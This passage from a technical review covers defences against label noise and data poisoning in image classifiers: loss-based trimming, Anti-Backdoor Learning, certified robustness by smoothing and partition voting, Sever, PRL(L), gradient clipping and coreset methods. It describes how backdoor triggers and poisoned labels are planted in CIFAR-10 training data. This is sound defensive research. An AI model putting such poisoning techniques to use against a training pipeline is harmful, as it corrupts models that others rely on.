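When the attacker also puts the trigger into training images, experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the loss on those images is high or low. Shen and Sanghavi marked 250 CIFAR-10 images with a small shape and labeled them as the target class. Early in training, the network was less accurate on these images than on clean ones. Iterative trimming with a keep rate of 98% therefore removed most of them, and attack success fell from 96–98% to 0.1–1.3%. This worked only when the filtering rounds stopped early.

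In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data with each of nine attacks in turn. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on backdoored images than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks the loss on backdoored images was almost zero after two epochs. A filter that keeps small-loss examples would therefore keep the backdoored images.

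The number of poisoned images probably explains much of the difference. A batch of 128 contains about 13 backdoored images when 10% of the training set is poisoned, but fewer than one on average when 250 of 50,000 images are poisoned. These images all push the network to connect the trigger with the target class, so the early push is about 20 times stronger at the higher rate. If learning time were inversely proportional to that push, a trigger learned in two epochs at the higher rate would take about 40 at the lower one. By then the network would have learned most of the clean images. Li and colleagues also found that the loss on backdoored images fell faster as they raised the poisoning rate.

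How easily the network can learn the trigger also matters. Loss fell faster for stronger attacks, and the network was slower to learn two attacks designed to act on its internal features. Li and colleagues point out that earlier work with the opposite finding used only simple BadNets attacks, which stamp a fixed pattern on the image. But their own nine attacks included BadNets, and at 10% the network learned it quickly too, so the type of trigger can't be the whole explanation. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, also reports that networks usually learn poisoned examples faster, with exceptions for BadNets.

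Reversing the filter and dropping the examples with the lowest loss doesn't solve the problem. Some backdoored images still have a high loss, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images left. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss as well. Anti-Backdoor Learning therefore works in two stages:

1. For the first 20 epochs, whenever an example's loss drops below 0.5, the method reverses its gradient to push the loss back up. The loss on clean images stays near that level, but many backdoored images slip below it.
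2. The method sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the rest of training, it lowers the loss on all the other examples and raises it on these.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced average attack success from 97.7% to 7.7% and raised accuracy on ordinary images from 83.6% to 84.8%. It reduced attack success to between 5% and 27% even when half of the training images were poisoned. When 70% were poisoned, two of the four attacks tested succeeded more than 60% of the time.

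Small-loss selection flags examples with high loss, while Anti-Backdoor Learning flags examples with low loss. The right choice depends on how many examples the attacker has poisoned and how easy the trigger is to learn, and the defender usually doesn't know either.

### Certificates that need no detection

Another kind of defence certifies individual predictions instead of trying to find the wrong labels. For each test input, it computes a number r and guarantees that changing up to r training labels would not change the prediction. So if at most r training labels are wrong, the classifier makes the same prediction it would have made with correct labels. That prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which r is at least a given value.

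Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain such certificates by randomised smoothing. Imagine flipping each training label at random with probability q, training a classifier on the result, and repeating this for every possible pattern of flips. The final prediction is the majority vote, with each pattern weighted by its probability. Changing one real label only slightly alters the probabilities of these patterns, so a clear majority survives several changes. With two classes and a share p of the vote for the winner, the prediction is safe for any r up to

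$$\frac{\log\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

With q = 0.4, a 99% majority certifies 19 changes and a 99.9% majority certifies 34. With q = 0.1, a 99% majority certifies none. More random flipping therefore lets a given majority certify more changes, but it also makes large majorities harder to get. A tighter calculation roughly doubles the number of changes certified.

Training all those networks would be impossible, so Rosenfeld and colleagues fit a linear classifier by least squares to features learned without the labels. Its score is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the vote with a formula. On CIFAR-10, the method classified half of the test images correctly and certified those predictions against 175 label changes, or 0.35% of the training set. On the dogs and fish, it certified 81.3% of test images against the 23 changes that defeated the undefended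 classifier. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) argues that smoothing doesn't scale well to large datasets and proposes training the model on deliberately poisoned labels instead.

Voting over separate parts of the data gives larger certificates. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into k parts by a rule that ignores the labels, train one classifier on each part and let them vote. A changed label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the lead by two, so no certificate can exceed k/2 label changes. If 900 of 1,000 classifiers vote "cat" and 60 vote "dog", the prediction survives about 420 label changes.

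On CIFAR-10, each classifier is linear, but it uses features that a deep network has learned from all the training images without their labels:

| Parts | Labels per classifier | Changes certified for half of the test images | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| 250 | 200 | 124 | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |

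The larger certificate lowers accuracy by only about two points because most of the accuracy comes from the shared features. If the attacker can also add or remove images, the classifiers can't safely share features. Without shared features, half of the test images were certified against nine insertions or deletions when the data was split into 50 parts, and accuracy was 70.2%. With 250 parts, half were certified against five, and accuracy was 55.7%.

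A certificate for 392 changes covers less than 1% of the labels, so it gives no guarantee at the 40% error rates in earlier sections. It also falls short of the 1,000 changes with which FLIP nearly always succeeded, although FLIP wasn't designed to defeat a vote. Certificates can be much larger on easy problems, such as telling the digits 1 and 7 apart. On that task, Levine and Feizi certified every correctly classified test image, 95.5% of the total, against changes to 5,952 of 13,007 labels. This doesn't contradict the floor of ε, because the certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same.

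*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors if the trigger doesn't already fool a classifier trained on clean data. The certificate then has to be computed for the image with the trigger, while the figures above are for ordinary test images. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any method can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as each classifier needs as few examples as possible to learn the task.

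Levine and Feizi's certificate makes the worst-case assumption that changing a single label can change any classifier's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many label changes it would take to change each classifier's vote, then find the fewest that would overturn the overall vote. With ten parts, a certificate based on the worst-case assumption can never exceed five changes. The exact method certified a median of 219 changes with ten parts, and 173 with 1,000 parts, for correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. These medians leave out misclassified images, so they aren't comparable with the 392 above.

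In some tests, a single network with no vote did better still, keeping its certified accuracy above the trivial level for up to 1,000 changed labels. It needs strong regularisation, which limits each label's influence and can lower accuracy on clean data, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues say this accuracy remains competitive.

These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The CIFAR-10 network also has no non-linear units, so its output is a linear function of features learned beforehand without labels. An earlier method works on networks of ordinary width by tracking how far label changes could move the parameters, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that its bounds become useless after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

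## Limiting how far corrupted examples move the average gradient

The certificates in the last section limit how far wrong labels can change a prediction, while other defences limit how far they can change each training step. SGD updates the model using the average gradient, so a wrong label affects a step only by shifting that average. If the shift is small, the example can stay in the batch without anyone having to find out whether its label is wrong.

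In a batch of 100, an example whose gradient has length 1 contributes 0.01 to the average. Ten such examples contribute 0.1 if their gradients all point the same way, but only about 0.03 if they point in unrelated directions. A defence therefore has to limit their combined effect.

### How much a biased gradient costs

Let φ be the clean objective, the average loss under correct labels. With corrupted labels, each step uses

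$$g_t=\nabla\varphi(\theta_t)+b_t+n_t$$

where $n_t$ is random noise from drawing a small batch, which averages out to zero, and $b_t$ is the bias that the wrong labels cause. Liu and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on agnostic corruption, prove a standard result about such steps. It assumes that the bias never exceeds a length ζ, that the noise has an expected squared length of at most s², and that the slope of φ changes by at most L per unit of distance.

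The proof starts from one step of size γ ≤ 1/L. Because the slope can't change abruptly, the expected loss after the step satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\varphi(\theta_{t+1})\le\varphi(\theta_t)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\nabla\varphi(\theta_t)\|^2+\frac{\gamma}{2}\|b_t\|^2+\frac{L\gamma^2}{2}s^2$$

Noise aside, the clean loss falls as long as the clean gradient is longer than the bias. Over T steps the total fall can't exceed F, the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Adding up the steps and rearranging gives

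$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\varphi(\theta_t)\|^2\le\frac{2F}{\gamma T}+\gamma Ls^2+\zeta^2$$

With a step size proportional to 1/√T, longer training shrinks the first two terms towards zero. The last term does not shrink, so the squared clean gradient ends up of order ζ². No better bound is possible in general. For example, if φ(θ) = θ²/2 and every step has the same bias ζ, training settles at θ = −ζ, where the clean gradient has length exactly ζ.

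The result covers deep networks because it doesn't require φ to be convex, but it guarantees only stationarity. This guarantee applies to the average or best step, not necessarily the last.

### Estimating a mean when some samples are corrupt

The clean gradient is the mean of the gradients the examples would have under their true labels. Keeping ζ small is therefore a robust mean estimation problem. An adversary inspects n samples and replaces a fraction ε of them, and the estimator must recover the original mean as closely as it can.

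In one dimension, the median limits the effect of outliers well. Suppose the clean samples follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and an adversary adds outliers far to the right until they make up 10% of the data. The outliers can shift the mean by any amount, but they shift the median by only 0.14.

A network's gradient has one coordinate for each parameter. If the outliers lie far out in every coordinate, taking the median of each coordinate separately gives an error of 0.14 in each one, which combines over d coordinates to 0.14√d, or 140 for a million parameters. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that the error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the samples, can also grow in proportion to √d. Under the weaker assumption that the clean samples have a standard deviation of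 at most σ in every direction, *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) bounds the error of the coordinate-wise median by 3σ√d.

Dropping extreme samples doesn't solve the problem either. With a million coordinates, a typical clean sample lies about 1,000 from the mean, because many small deviations add up. An adversary can put 10% of the samples at that distance, all in one direction. Their distance doesn't make them look unusual, but together they move the mean by 100.

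Corrupted samples increase the variance along the adversary's chosen direction, from 1 for clean samples to about 90,000 for the corrupted set. Given enough samples, an algorithm can find the direction of greatest variance, remove the samples that lie farthest out along it, and repeat until no direction has unusually high variance.

The Tukey median, an older method, also avoids the factor of √d by combining medians over all directions, but computing it is NP-hard in general. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the first efficient algorithms with an error independent of d appeared in 2016, including one in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2017) then reduced the number of samples that algorithm needs and raised the share of corrupted samples it can handle.

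If we assume only that the variance is at most σ² in every direction, no method can guarantee an error below about σ√ε. Suppose a share ε of the clean samples lies at σ/√ε and the rest lie at zero. The variance is just under σ² and the mean is σ√ε. An adversary can replace the distant samples with zeros, leaving data that look like clean samples with mean zero.

### Sever: filtering by the direction of greatest variance

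In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) use a robust mean estimator to compute the gradient at every step of gradient descent. They prove recovery guarantees for linear regression, logistic regression and related models. The proofs assume that the expected loss is convex and curves upwards in every direction, which rules out deep networks.

Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, filter less often and don't need convexity. Their method works as follows:

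1. Train the model on all the remaining examples until the average gradient is small.
2. Compute every example's gradient at the final parameters and subtract the average.
3. Arrange these centred gradients as the rows of a matrix and find its top singular vector v, the direction in which they vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection, $\tau_i=\left((\nabla\ell_i-\bar\nabla)\cdot v\right)^2$.
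5. If the total score is low enough, stop. Otherwise, draw a random threshold between zero and the highest score, remove every example at or above it, and return to step 1.

The random threshold removes each example with a probability proportional to its score, so when corrupted examples account for most of the total score, the filter removes more of them than clean ones on average.

The theorem assumes that at least a share 1 − ε of the examples are good in two respects. At all allowed parameters, their gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and their average lies within σ√ε of the true expected gradient. If training in step 1 reduces the average gradient to a length of at most η, then with a probability of at least 90% Sever returns parameters at which

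$$\|\nabla\varphi(\theta)\|\le\eta+O(\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon)$$

Here φ is the expected clean loss over the whole distribution. If the allowed parameters form a bounded region, the theorem has a slightly different form at the region's edge. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. When the variance in the last filtering test is too small to justify removing anything, the remaining corrupted examples can't have moved the average gradient far, so a point that is nearly stationary for the remaining data is also nearly stationary for φ.

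For convex losses, the guarantee also bounds the excess over the minimum loss, which is at most the length of the gradient times the distance to the minimum. In a region of radius r, Sever's excess loss is therefore O(r(σ√ε + η)). If the loss also curves upwards at a rate of at least ξ in every direction, the excess is O((σ²ε + η²)/ξ). A deep network's loss need not satisfy either inequality, so the guarantee then covers only the size of the gradient.

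The guarantee can be weak even for simple models. For logistic regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound on excess loss of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the fraction of corrupted examples. When 1% of examples are corrupted, ε^(1/4) is 0.32, almost half the loss of 0.69 that results from always predicting a probability of one half.

The theorem also needs a lot of data. Its conditions hold with high probability once the number of examples reaches the order of d/(σ²ε) times a logarithm. With σ = 1 and ε = 10%, that is 16 million examples for the Inception network, which has 1.6 million parameters, ignoring constants and the logarithm. CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Fewer examples might be enough, but the proof doesn't show that.

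Experiments with a linear spam classifier show why Sever repeats the filtering. Diakonikolas and colleagues added poisoned emails amounting to 3% of the data, using the attack by Koh and colleagues. After two rounds of filtering, the test error was at most 7% for 42 of 48 attacks, compared with 3% on clean data, but it reached 13.5% for one of the others. In the other six cases, the model classified some poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and the filter couldn't detect them. After the filter removed other poisoned emails, it could detect these, and a third round reduced the error to at most 7.4%. These experiments removed a fixed share of examples in each round, a simpler rule that the theorem doesn't cover.

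Sever's memory and computing requirements are an obstacle for deep networks. The matrix has one row per example and one column per parameter, so 60,000 examples and a million parameters give 60 billion numbers, or 240 gigabytes at four bytes each. A program can find the top singular vector without storing the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose while recomputing the gradients a batch at a time. Liu and colleagues' conclusion that Sever can't be applied to deep networks on current hardware is therefore too strong as a general claim. But this method takes several extra passes over the data in each round, and Sever also has to retrain the network after each round.

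Diakonikolas and colleagues also mention that real data often have a few directions of very high variance even when nothing is corrupt. This makes σ large, which weakens the guarantee, and it makes corrupted gradients along those directions harder to detect.

### Filtering by the loss-layer gradient

Sever allows an adversary to change inputs as well as labels. If only labels are corrupt, a cheaper method is possible, because the label enters an example's gradient $J(x)^\top(\mathbf p-\mathbf y)$ only through the loss-layer gradient **p** − **y**. PRL(L), the method of Liu and colleagues, uses this fact in every batch:

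1. Compute the length of each example's loss-layer gradient, which is ‖**p** − **y**‖ for cross-entropy.
2. Drop the share of examples with the longest ones. This share rises gradually to ε over the first few epochs.
3. Average the full gradients of the remaining examples and take a step.

For squared loss, this drops the same examples as trimming by loss. For cross-entropy, the two rankings can differ.

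Liu and colleagues also describe PRL(G), which ranks examples by the length of their full gradient. Its error bound is of order ε√d, and it needs a separate gradient for each example. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 37 seconds with ordinary training, 55 with PRL(L) and 146 with PRL(G).

The guarantee for PRL(L) comes from a lemma about any filter that drops a fraction ε of a batch. In the lemma, C is the largest factor by which any $J(x)^\top$ can stretch a vector, k is the largest norm of a loss-layer gradient in the batch when every example has its true label, and v is the largest norm of a loss-layer gradient among the corrupted examples that the filter keeps. The gradient of a clean example then has norm at most Ck, and the gradient of a corrupted example that the filter keeps has norm at most Cv.

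Take a batch of m examples with εm corrupted labels. In the worst case, the filter keeps all of them and drops εm clean examples instead. The average it computes can then differ from the clean average in four ways:

| Examples | Number | Effect on the average | Largest error | With ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and kept | (1 − 2ε)m | Each counts for 1/((1 − ε)m) instead of 1/m | Ck·ε(1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε) | 0.089 Ck |
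| Clean and dropped | εm | Their gradients are missing | Ck·ε | 0.100 Ck |
| Corrupted: gradients under the true labels | εm | These gradients are missing | Ck·ε | 0.100 Ck |
| Corrupted: gradients under the wrong labels | εm | These gradients are added | Cv·ε/(1 − ε) | 0.111 Cv |

Adding the rows gives Lemma 1:

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{kept}}\|\le Ck\,\frac{3\varepsilon-4\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon}+Cv\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

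In regression, an adversary can make v as large as it likes by choosing an absurd target, so a filter that drops examples at random has no useful bound. PRL(L) guarantees that v is at most k. If a corrupted example survives, and the batch has no more corrupted examples than the filter drops, then the filter must have dropped a clean one. That clean example had a loss-layer gradient at least as long as the survivor's. With v = k, the bound simplifies to

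$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{kept}}\|\le 4\varepsilon Ck$$

Using this as ζ in the theorem on biased gradients gives a stationarity guarantee of order ε for deep networks. For a vector of q regression targets, k can grow with √q. For cross-entropy, ‖**p** − **y**‖ is at most √2, so v is bounded even without a filter.

The condition on the batch often fails in practice. If 40% of labels are wrong and the filter drops 51 of every 128 examples, almost half of all batches contain more wrong labels than the filter drops. Dropping 64 would reduce that share to under 1%. Liu and colleagues give the same reason for their finding that overestimating ε usually helps. They tested a two-network version modelled on Co-teaching. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pair-flip noise, accuracy was 65.1% when the filter dropped 35% of examples, 73.8% when it dropped 45% and 79.4% when it dropped 55%. But under 70% symmetric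 noise, dropping 80% instead of 70% lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 54.9%.

The constant 4 also weakens the guarantee. No individual clean gradient is longer than Ck, so their average can't be either. At corruption rates of 25% or more, 4εCk is at least Ck, so every set of parameters satisfies the guarantee, including those of an untrained network. At 5%, the guarantee allows a clean average gradient of up to a fifth of Ck.

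Liu and colleagues treat k as a small constant, since large networks can fit their training data. But k depends on the true labels, and a network that fits its training data also fits the wrong labels in it. If it has memorised the label "truck" on a photograph of a cat, it gives "cat" a probability near zero, and this one example makes k close to √2. So k is small only if the network predicts the true class of the mislabelled examples too, which is what the defence is meant to achieve.

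Sever's bound can be tighter than PRL(L)'s, even though it scales with √ε rather than ε. Sever's σ measures how much clean gradients vary in any single direction, while Ck limits their total length. If all the clean gradients had length Ck and were spread evenly over 10,000 directions, σ would be Ck/100. At a corruption rate of 1%, σ√ε would then be 0.001Ck, ignoring Sever's unstated constant, compared with 0.04Ck for PRL(L). PRL(L) can achieve the ε rate because a cap on gradient length can exclude the rare, distant samples that make an error of order σ√ε unavoidable.

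With a single output, changing a label only rescales its example's gradient, so Liu and colleagues also suggest that corrupted labels are unlikely to change the gradient's direction systematically. But the scale factor can be negative. With squared loss and a prediction of 0, for example, changing the target from 1 to −1 reverses the gradient. Rescaling many gradients can also change the direction of their average, as in one of the label-flipping attacks described earlier. The lemma doesn't rely on Liu and colleagues' suggestion.

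### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold τ and leaves its direction alone:

$$\text{clip}_\tau(g)=g\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|g\|}\right)$$

Practitioners usually clip the average gradient of each batch to keep training stable, but this can't correct the gradient's direction once wrong labels have changed it. In tests by Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 45% pair-flip noise, accuracy was 48.0% both with and without this clipping.

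Clipping each example's gradient before averaging limits how far any one example can move the average, but many short gradients in the same wrong direction can still add up. Liu and colleagues tested clipping on a network that predicts the positions of facial features, with 40% of the training targets corrupted. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean. When the wrong targets were random numbers, clipping raised R² from 0.66 to 0.82. When the wrong targets all came from one false linear rule, clipping raised R² from −32.2 to −1.6, which is still worse than always guessing the mean. PRL(G) scored 0.86 in that test.

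Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, prove that clipping can fail even when label errors are random. They study linear two-class models that train on one example at a time. In this setting, clipping amounts to making the loss linear once an example fits badly enough, so a mislabeled example past that point contributes a gradient of the same size however badly it fits. They show that for any clipping threshold, there is a data set that a straight boundary separates perfectly, but where symmetric label noise makes the linear classifier that minimizes this loss no better than guessing. This is a worst case, and they expect real data and non-linear networks to suffer less.

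Their alternative clips only one factor of the gradient, the derivative of −log p, where p is the probability of the given label. This derivative is −1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Capping its size at τ gives the loss

$$\ell=\begin{cases}-\log p & \text{if } p>1/\tau\\ -\tau p+\log\tau+1 & \text{if } p\le 1/\tau\end{cases}$$

This loss never exceeds log τ + 1, or 3.3 for τ = 10. Its gradient with respect to the scores is the usual one multiplied by min(1, τp), so it is a form of re-weighting. With τ = 10, a label with probability 0.3 keeps full weight, while one with probability 0.01 has a weight of 0.1. As *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) explains, the loss becomes nearly flat for badly fitted examples, so outliers have small gradients.

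Menon and colleagues prove that, under symmetric noise, the classifier with the lowest loss on clean data has a loss on noisy data within a constant of the lowest possible. This rules out the extreme failure above, but it doesn't bound the test error of the classifier that training finds. Extending the result to asymmetric or instance-dependent noise would need stronger assumptions.

They tested both kinds of clipping on a 50-layer network with symmetric noise. Test accuracy in per cent was:

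| Training | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, no noise | CIFAR-100, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.4 | 61.4 | 40.6 | 66.6 | 29.9 |
| With the batch gradient clipped | 88.3 | 56.7 | 44.2 | 28.8 | 14.7 |
| With only the derivative of −log p clipped | 91.6 | 83.6 | 72.2 | 66.2 | 44.4 |

The comparison is probably unfair to ordinary clipping, because the clipping threshold was so low that accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by more than half even without noise. The modified loss's gain over plain cross-entropy doesn't depend on that threshold.

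The modified loss also needs a suitable τ. As τ grows, it approaches a loss that is linear in p, which resists symmetric noise but gives hard examples very little weight. On CIFAR-100, the linear loss reached only 12.1% accuracy even when all the labels were correct. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each label a probability of about 0.01, so almost every example starts with a tiny gradient.

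### Choosing a subset by its gradients

Sever and PRL(L) remove examples that stand out, while CRUST, the method in *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels* (2020), picks examples that represent many others. Correctly labelled examples tend to form large clusters in gradient space, while examples with random wrong labels are more scattered. Within each labelled class, CRUST looks for medoids, which are examples chosen so that all the others lie close to one of them in gradient space. It then trains on the medoids, giving more weight to those that represent more examples.

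The method aims to select a subset on which the rows of J(x) lie close to a small number of directions. A network can then learn the patterns the subset shares but has little room to fit individual exceptions. Li and colleagues use the same idea to prove that early stopping resists label noise. The guarantee here sets the same limit on the share of wrong labels, but within the chosen subset, so it applies only if the selection has already removed enough of them. If an attacker gave many near-identical images the same wrong label, the images would form a tight cluster, and the method would probably choose a medoid from it.

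CRUST uses far less memory than Sever because it compares gradients only at the last layer. For CIFAR-10, the loss-layer gradient has ten numbers per image, compared with 1.6 million for the full gradient of the Inception network, so the gradients for the whole training set take up two megabytes instead of 320 gigabytes. For two examples with the same label, the difference between their loss-layer gradients is the difference between the network's predictions for them, so the comparison ignores any differences in J(x).

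*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) uses medoids to find attacks that slightly alter images whose labels look right. The attacker makes the gradients of these images resemble that of one target image with a wrong label, so that the network learns to misclassify the target. When the network was trained from scratch, only about 8% of 500 altered images were responsible for the attack's success. Their gradients became isolated after a few epochs, because each moved away from its own class along a different path, but these images didn't have the highest loss.

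EPIC repeatedly assigns every example to the nearest medoid of its class and drops any medoid with no other example assigned to it. It ran 6.9 times as fast as the best earlier defence, with similar accuracy and protection. But a correctly labelled example, such as the hairless cat described earlier, could also have an isolated gradient, and EPIC would then drop it.

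## Loss filtering and gradient control compared

Liu and colleagues claim a stronger guarantee for PRL(L), which drops the examples with the largest loss-layer gradient norms, than for filters based on loss. The near-optimal results for trimming by loss cover only linear models, while the stationarity guarantee for PRL(L) extends to deep networks. But the lack of a theorem for loss filters in deep networks may only mean that nobody has proved one. To judge the claim, we need to know how differently the two kinds of filter behave and how much the PRL(L) bound rules out.

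### Where the two rankings differ

Under squared loss, the example with the highest loss also has the longest loss-layer gradient, so PRL(L) and loss filtering drop the same examples. The same is true in two-class classification with cross-entropy. If p is the probability the model assigns to the given label, the loss is −log p and the loss-layer gradient has length √2(1 − p), so both fall as p rises.

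With more classes, the length also depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability. Expanding the square gives

$$\|\mathbf p-\mathbf y\|^2 = 1+\|\mathbf p\|^2-2p_y$$

Cross-entropy depends only on $p_y$, the probability of the given label. The term $\|\mathbf p\|^2=\sum_i p_i^2$ measures how concentrated the prediction is, from 1/K for a uniform guess to 1 for complete certainty. Liu and colleagues give an example with ten classes:

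| | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the given label | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Other classes | 0.08 each | One at 0.34, the rest at 0.10 or less |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| Squared length of the loss-layer gradient | 0.576 | 0.632 |

A loss filter drops A first, while PRL(L) drops B first. Liu and colleagues argue that B is more likely to be mislabelled because the network gives another class a high probability. That is a reasonable guess, but the network can make the same prediction for an ambiguous image with a correct label.

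The rankings can differ much more than this. Suppose one label has a probability of 0.01, with the rest spread evenly over nine classes, and another has a probability of 0.26, with the rest on one other class. The gradient lengths are 1.044 and 1.047, respectively. PRL(L) therefore drops the label with probability 0.26 first, although its loss is 1.35, compared with 4.61 for the other label.

The formula also shows that gradient ranking has no advantage over loss ranking among near-identical images. A network gives these images nearly the same prediction, so $\|\mathbf p\|^2$ is the same for all of them and only $p_y$ varies. Both filters therefore rank the images' labels in the same order. In the earlier example, where an attacker gives 60 of 100 near-identical images the same wrong label, PRL(L) would remove the right labels first, just as a loss filter would.

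PRL(G), which ranks examples by the full gradient, can differ more from a ranking by loss. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\tfrac12x_1^2+50x_2^2$. At (1000, 1) its value is 500,050 and its gradient has length 1,005. At (495, −49.5) its value is 245,025, but its gradient is about five times as long. A loss filter could therefore keep an example that has a large effect on training. However, much of the variation in gradient length may come from J(x), which doesn't depend on the label, so a long gradient is better evidence that an example influences training than that its label is wrong.

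### A similar guarantee without a filter

The bound for PRL(L) is 4εCk, where C is the largest factor by which $J(x)^\top$ can stretch a vector, and k is the length of the longest loss-layer gradient in the batch under the true labels. The derivations below use the same assumptions but don't appear in Liu and colleagues' paper.

Suppose an adversary changes a label from "cat" to "truck". The prediction **p** stays the same, while one entry of **y** falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. The loss-layer gradient therefore changes by a vector of length exactly √2, and the full gradient changes by at most √2·C. If the adversary changes a share ε of the labels, the average gradient moves by at most

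$$\sqrt2\,\varepsilon C\approx 1.41\,\varepsilon C$$

This holds without any filter. Using it as ζ in the theorem on biased gradients gives ordinary SGD with cross-entropy a stationarity guarantee of order ε against any change of labels. The guarantee needs no estimate of ε and no limit on the number of wrong labels in each batch.

The PRL(L) bound of 4εCk is smaller only if k is below √2/4, or about 0.35. An untrained ten-class network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has k = 0.95, which makes the bound 3.8εC. To bring k below 0.35, the network must give the true class a probability of about two-thirds or more on every example in the batch, including the mislabelled ones.

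A closer look at the proof improves the bound for PRL(L). Suppose the filter keeps a mislabelled example, and the batch contains no more wrong labels than the filter drops. The example's loss-layer gradient is then no longer than k under the wrong label, as the proof shows, and no longer than k under the true label, by the definition of k. These two vectors differ by a vector of length √2, so k must be at least √2/2, or about 0.71. There are therefore two cases:

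- If k is below 0.71, the filter removes every wrong label. The only error comes from the missing examples and is at most 2εCk, which is less than the unfiltered bound.
- If k is 0.71 or more, wrong labels may survive. The bound of 4εCk is then at least 2.8εC, twice the unfiltered bound.

So the guarantee for PRL(L) improves on the one for ordinary training only when the filter catches every wrong label. Gradient control was meant to avoid this requirement. A loss filter also catches every wrong label if the network gives each true class a probability above one half, because every wrong label then has a probability below one half.

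### The same guarantee for loss filtering

A similar argument gives loss filtering its own bound. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p, so the loss-layer gradient has a length between 1 − p and √2(1 − p). Suppose a loss filter keeps a wrong label with probability q. If the batch contains no more wrong labels than the filter drops, it must have dropped a correct label with a probability p no higher than q. The length of the kept example's gradient is then at most

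$$\sqrt2\,(1-q)\;\le\;\sqrt2\,(1-p)\;\le\;\sqrt2\,k$$

PRL(L) bounds this quantity, which is v in Lemma 1, by k instead of √2·k. At a corruption rate of 10%, the lemma's bound is 4.46εCk for loss filtering and 4εCk for PRL(L). Under cross-entropy, ranking by gradient length therefore lowers the bound by about a tenth but leaves its order unchanged.

This derivation covers a single network that ranks each batch by its own losses. It doesn't cover Co-teaching, in which each network trains on examples ranked by the other. For the same reason, the theorem for PRL(L) doesn't cover the two-network version of PRL(L).

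### Memorisation can satisfy the guarantee

A network that has memorised every label gives each one a probability of one. Its correctly labelled examples contribute nothing to the gradient of the clean objective, and each mislabelled example has a loss-layer gradient of length √2 under its true label. The clean gradient is therefore at most √2·εC, which is within the bound for ordinary training and well within the PRL(L) bound of 4εCk, which is about 5.7εC because k is √2 for this network.

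The clean loss can still be very high. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong and the network gives the true class of each mislabelled example a probability of 0.0001. The average clean loss is then about 3.7, compared with 2.3 for guessing uniformly among ten classes. Unless we assume that k stays small, the guarantee doesn't exclude the outcome that filtering is meant to prevent.

Sever also fails on this network because every training gradient is zero, so it finds no variance and removes nothing. This failure doesn't contradict Sever's theorem, which requires the average gradient on the good training examples to stay close to the average over all possible inputs. A network that memorises its training set can violate that condition.

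In regression with squared loss, by contrast, a single extreme target can move the average gradient by any amount, so ordinary training has no comparable bound and the filter is essential. But in this setting PRL(L) is itself a loss filter.

### Accuracy on CIFAR

Gradient ranking can still work better in practice, even if its guarantee adds little. Liu and colleagues tested it in 2021 with a nine-layer image network. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last ten epochs of three runs. The self-paced method here trains a single network and drops a fixed share of high-loss examples.

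| Data and noise | Ordinary training | Self-paced | PRL(L) | Co-teaching | PRL(L) with two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pair-flip 45% | 48.05 | 58.95 | 71.42 | 72.43 | 73.78 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 44.63 | 72.22 | 74.17 | 74.25 | 75.43 |
| CIFAR-100, pair-flip 45% | 27.66 | 27.55 | 33.31 | 29.71 | 34.43 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 20.47 | 37.89 | 38.38 | 38.79 | 40.64 |

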